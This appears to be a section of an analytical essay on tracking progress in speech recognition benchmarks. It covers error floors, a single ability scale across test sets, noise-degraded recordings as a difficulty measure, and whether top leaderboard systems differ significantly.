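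The scale also affects comparisons between test sets. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that the gap between the clean part of LibriSpeech and test-other had started to close, and took this as evidence that systems were becoming more robust. In Athena's list, the gap shrank from 7.6 points for the 2015 system to 2.1 points for the November 2019 system. The ratio of the test-other error rate to the clean error rate changed much less, from 2.5 to 2.05.

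### One scale for several speech tests

To link speech tests from different years, researchers need results from some older systems on several of the tests, and they need to apply the same normaliser to every transcript. The averages that Artificial Analysis publishes don't meet the second condition because its normalisation rules have changed between versions.

The statistical model has to handle counts of errors, because a long utterance can contain several. A simple version is

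expected errors = N × (f + e^(b − θ))

where N is the number of words in the reference, f is the test's error floor, b is its difficulty and θ is the system's ability. A gain of 0.69 in ability halves the part of the error that isn't due to the floor. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult utterances, so the model should allow the counts to vary more than they would if every word were an independent trial.

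Researchers have applied item response theory to speech recognisers, but for a different purpose. *A two-level Item Response Theory model to evaluate speech synthesis and recognition* (Oliveira, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) estimated the ability of recognisers together with the difficulty of artificial speech, then split that difficulty into a part due to the sentence and a part due to the voice. A follow-up, *Item Response Theory to Evaluate Speech Synthesis* (Oliveira and Prudêncio), describes the data. Text-to-speech services from four companies read 100 sentences in various voices, pitches and speeds, and four commercial recognisers transcribed the resulting 15,000 recordings.

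The study's model uses word accuracy instead of a right or wrong answer. Ability and difficulty both range from 0 to 1, and the log odds of the expected accuracy equal a slope times the difference between the log odds of ability and those of difficulty. Ho and colleagues use nearly the same formula for language benchmarks. The study's model requires accuracies between 0 and 1, so the negative accuracy of an utterance with a word error rate above 100% would need to be clipped. The study shows that the method can estimate difficulty for individual recordings, but it compares only four systems at one point in time.

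No study seems to have put speech test sets from different eras on a single scale. The Open ASR Leaderboard comes closest to having the necessary data. Srivastav and colleagues tested 86 systems on 12 datasets with the same normaliser and published the scripts, so others can add old systems that still run. However, the leaderboard doesn't include Switchboard, so most of the link to the systems of the 2010s would have to come from LibriSpeech, the test on which recent systems are closest to the floor.

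A single scale also assumes that one ability governs all kinds of speech, and LibriSpeech allows a small test of this. With no floor, the formula predicts that every system's error on test-other is the same multiple of its error on test-clean. Among the record-holders in Athena's list, that multiple fell from 2.5 to 2.05. A shared floor of about 0.8 points would explain almost all of the fall, because subtracting 0.8 from every error rate leaves a multiple between 2.7 and 2.9 for each system.

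Joining two tests to estimate the floor without an audit isn't reliable. The same calculation on IBM's 2017 and 2021 scores for Switchboard and CallHome gives a floor of 3.0%, which is more than correcting Switchboard's references removed from any system's error rate. The multiple also depends on a system's design. A 2019 paper in Athena's list describes two LibriSpeech systems. The traditional one makes 2.2 times as many errors on test-other as on the clean part, and the end-to-end one makes 3.3 times as many.

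Systems can change rank when they are tested on more varied recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 ranked seventh on the leaderboard's short English clips but first on long recordings, with an error of 7.32%. Cohere's system, which led on short clips, had an error of 9.73% on long ones. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen had a much lower error than OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo on short clips (5.63% versus 7.83%) but a slightly higher one on long recordings. If a single ability determined every score, the better system would lead on every test, apart from chance. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that the order may change because systems differ in how they divide up long recordings and handle hesitations.

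Systems of very different quality are easier to rank. On the 14 German sets, the best of the six recognisers had the lowest error on 12, and QuartzNet had the highest on 13. The gap between them still varied widely. QuartzNet made 7.8 times as many errors as the best system on HUI, a set of audiobook recordings, but only 1.5 times as many on TED talks. Fitting a separate slope for each test could account for that variation, but not for two systems that swap ranks between tests.

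The tests also need separate floors. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* cites a 1997 estimate that put human error at about 1% on read news, far below the 4% long cited for Switchboard. A difference this large makes it unlikely that all kinds of speech have the same floor, even though human error isn't itself the floor. A sensible first step would be to join tests of similar speech, such as several sets of read sentences, and to add telephone calls and meetings only if the systems rank in roughly the same order on them.

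### Noise as a measure of difficulty

Researchers can also make an old test harder by adding noise to its recordings. The reference transcripts stay the same, and researchers can set the noise level exactly. They usually express this level as the ratio of speech power to noise power, in decibels. At 20 decibels the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise, at 10 it is ten times as powerful, and at 0 they are equal.

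One could then measure the noise level at which each system reaches a fixed error rate, such as 15%. Progress would be the yearly change in that level, in decibels. This keeps the error rate well above the floor. With a floor of 1%, for example, a trend in halving times would show 93% of the true pace at an error rate of 15%.

A Turkish study offers a partial trial of the idea. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, reports results on 100 sentences under 20 conditions, designed by another team at the same university. Besides the clean recordings, there were three levels of noise, four levels of the audio compression used for internet calls, and all twelve combinations. People checked every reference transcript. The table gives word error rates for two unmodified versions of OpenAI's Whisper and for a version of Turbo that Gündüz had trained further on 997 hours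 of Turkish:

| System | Clean | Noise | Compression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 6.6% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Turbo with extra Turkish training | 9.2% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Whisper Base, a much smaller model | 26.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 48.2% |

Whisper Base makes 3.7 to 4.3 times as many errors as Turbo in all four columns, so degrading the audio multiplied both systems' errors by similar factors, as the formula for a single scale predicts. This is encouraging, but each column after the first averages several levels, so the columns don't show how errors grow as the noise increases.

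Degraded audio also helped distinguish similar systems. Gündüz tested five retrained versions of Turbo, and all had higher error rates than the original. On the clean recordings alone, the differences for the two closest versions could have been due to chance. Across all 20 conditions, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero for all five versions.

The retrained model in the table ranked first on a Turkish leaderboard's public MediaSpeech set with an error of 9.0%, about three points lower than the original Turbo's. On the leaderboard's private recordings, which its maintainer describes as noisy, its error was about one point higher than Turbo's. Gündüz calls this acoustic narrowing, meaning that extra training improves a system on familiar kinds of audio and makes it worse on others.

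In the 20-condition test, the retrained model trailed by 2.6 points on clean recordings and by the same average across all 20 conditions, so noise alone doesn't explain the reversal. The model probably fell behind because the test sentences came from a different source than most of its training data. Adding noise to an old test set would therefore miss some weaknesses that new recordings reveal.

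Gündüz's own check for the problem supports this. It used recordings from the same collections as the training data, and one retrained version had a lower error rate than Turbo, at 7.5% versus 8.0%. On the other team's 20 conditions, the same version did worse than Turbo, at 12.2% versus 10.9%. Harder speech tests meant to track progress should therefore use recordings from sources that developers don't train on.

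Noise also has drawbacks as a scale. Very loud noise makes some words impossible to recover, which puts a new floor under the error rate. Developers can train on the same kinds of noise used in the test, and a system that copes with traffic may still fail when several people talk at once. Equal steps in decibels are not necessarily equal steps in ability, and the same is true of equal steps in human working time on METR's time horizon. Tracking the trend at a fixed noise level avoids this last problem, and archived systems like Apple's could supply the early data points.

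### Whether the best systems can be told apart

To track the record, researchers need to know whether a new leader is really better than the last one. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined this for ten public leaderboards in different fields. For speech, Oh took the 20 best of 39 systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in October 2025 and compared every pair across the leaderboard's eight short English test sets. First and second place were 0.11 percentage points apart. Only 17 of the 190 pairs (9%) differed significantly at the usual 5% level.

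Three checks tested how firmly the average scores support the ranking, and 46% of system pairs failed at least one. In 35% of pairs, the system with the better average won on no more than half of the test sets. In 32%, removing a single test set was enough to reverse the order. The third check was whether the gap between the two systems was large compared with how much it varied between test sets.

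The 9% figure may understate how much the systems differ, because Oh's significance test uses only eight average scores per system. With so few scores, the usual two-sided version gives a significant result only if the weaker system wins on at most two sets, and by small margins. A benchmark for predictions from tables of data, which also has eight sets, had a similarly low figure of 7%. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, 75% of pairs differed significantly.

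Comparing two systems utterance by utterance, as Gündüz did with the Turkish recordings, would use far more of the evidence. Test-other alone would provide 2,939 comparisons instead of one. More comparisons can show that a small difference isn't due to chance, but not whether it comes from better recognition or from a closer match to the mistakes and conventions in the reference transcripts.
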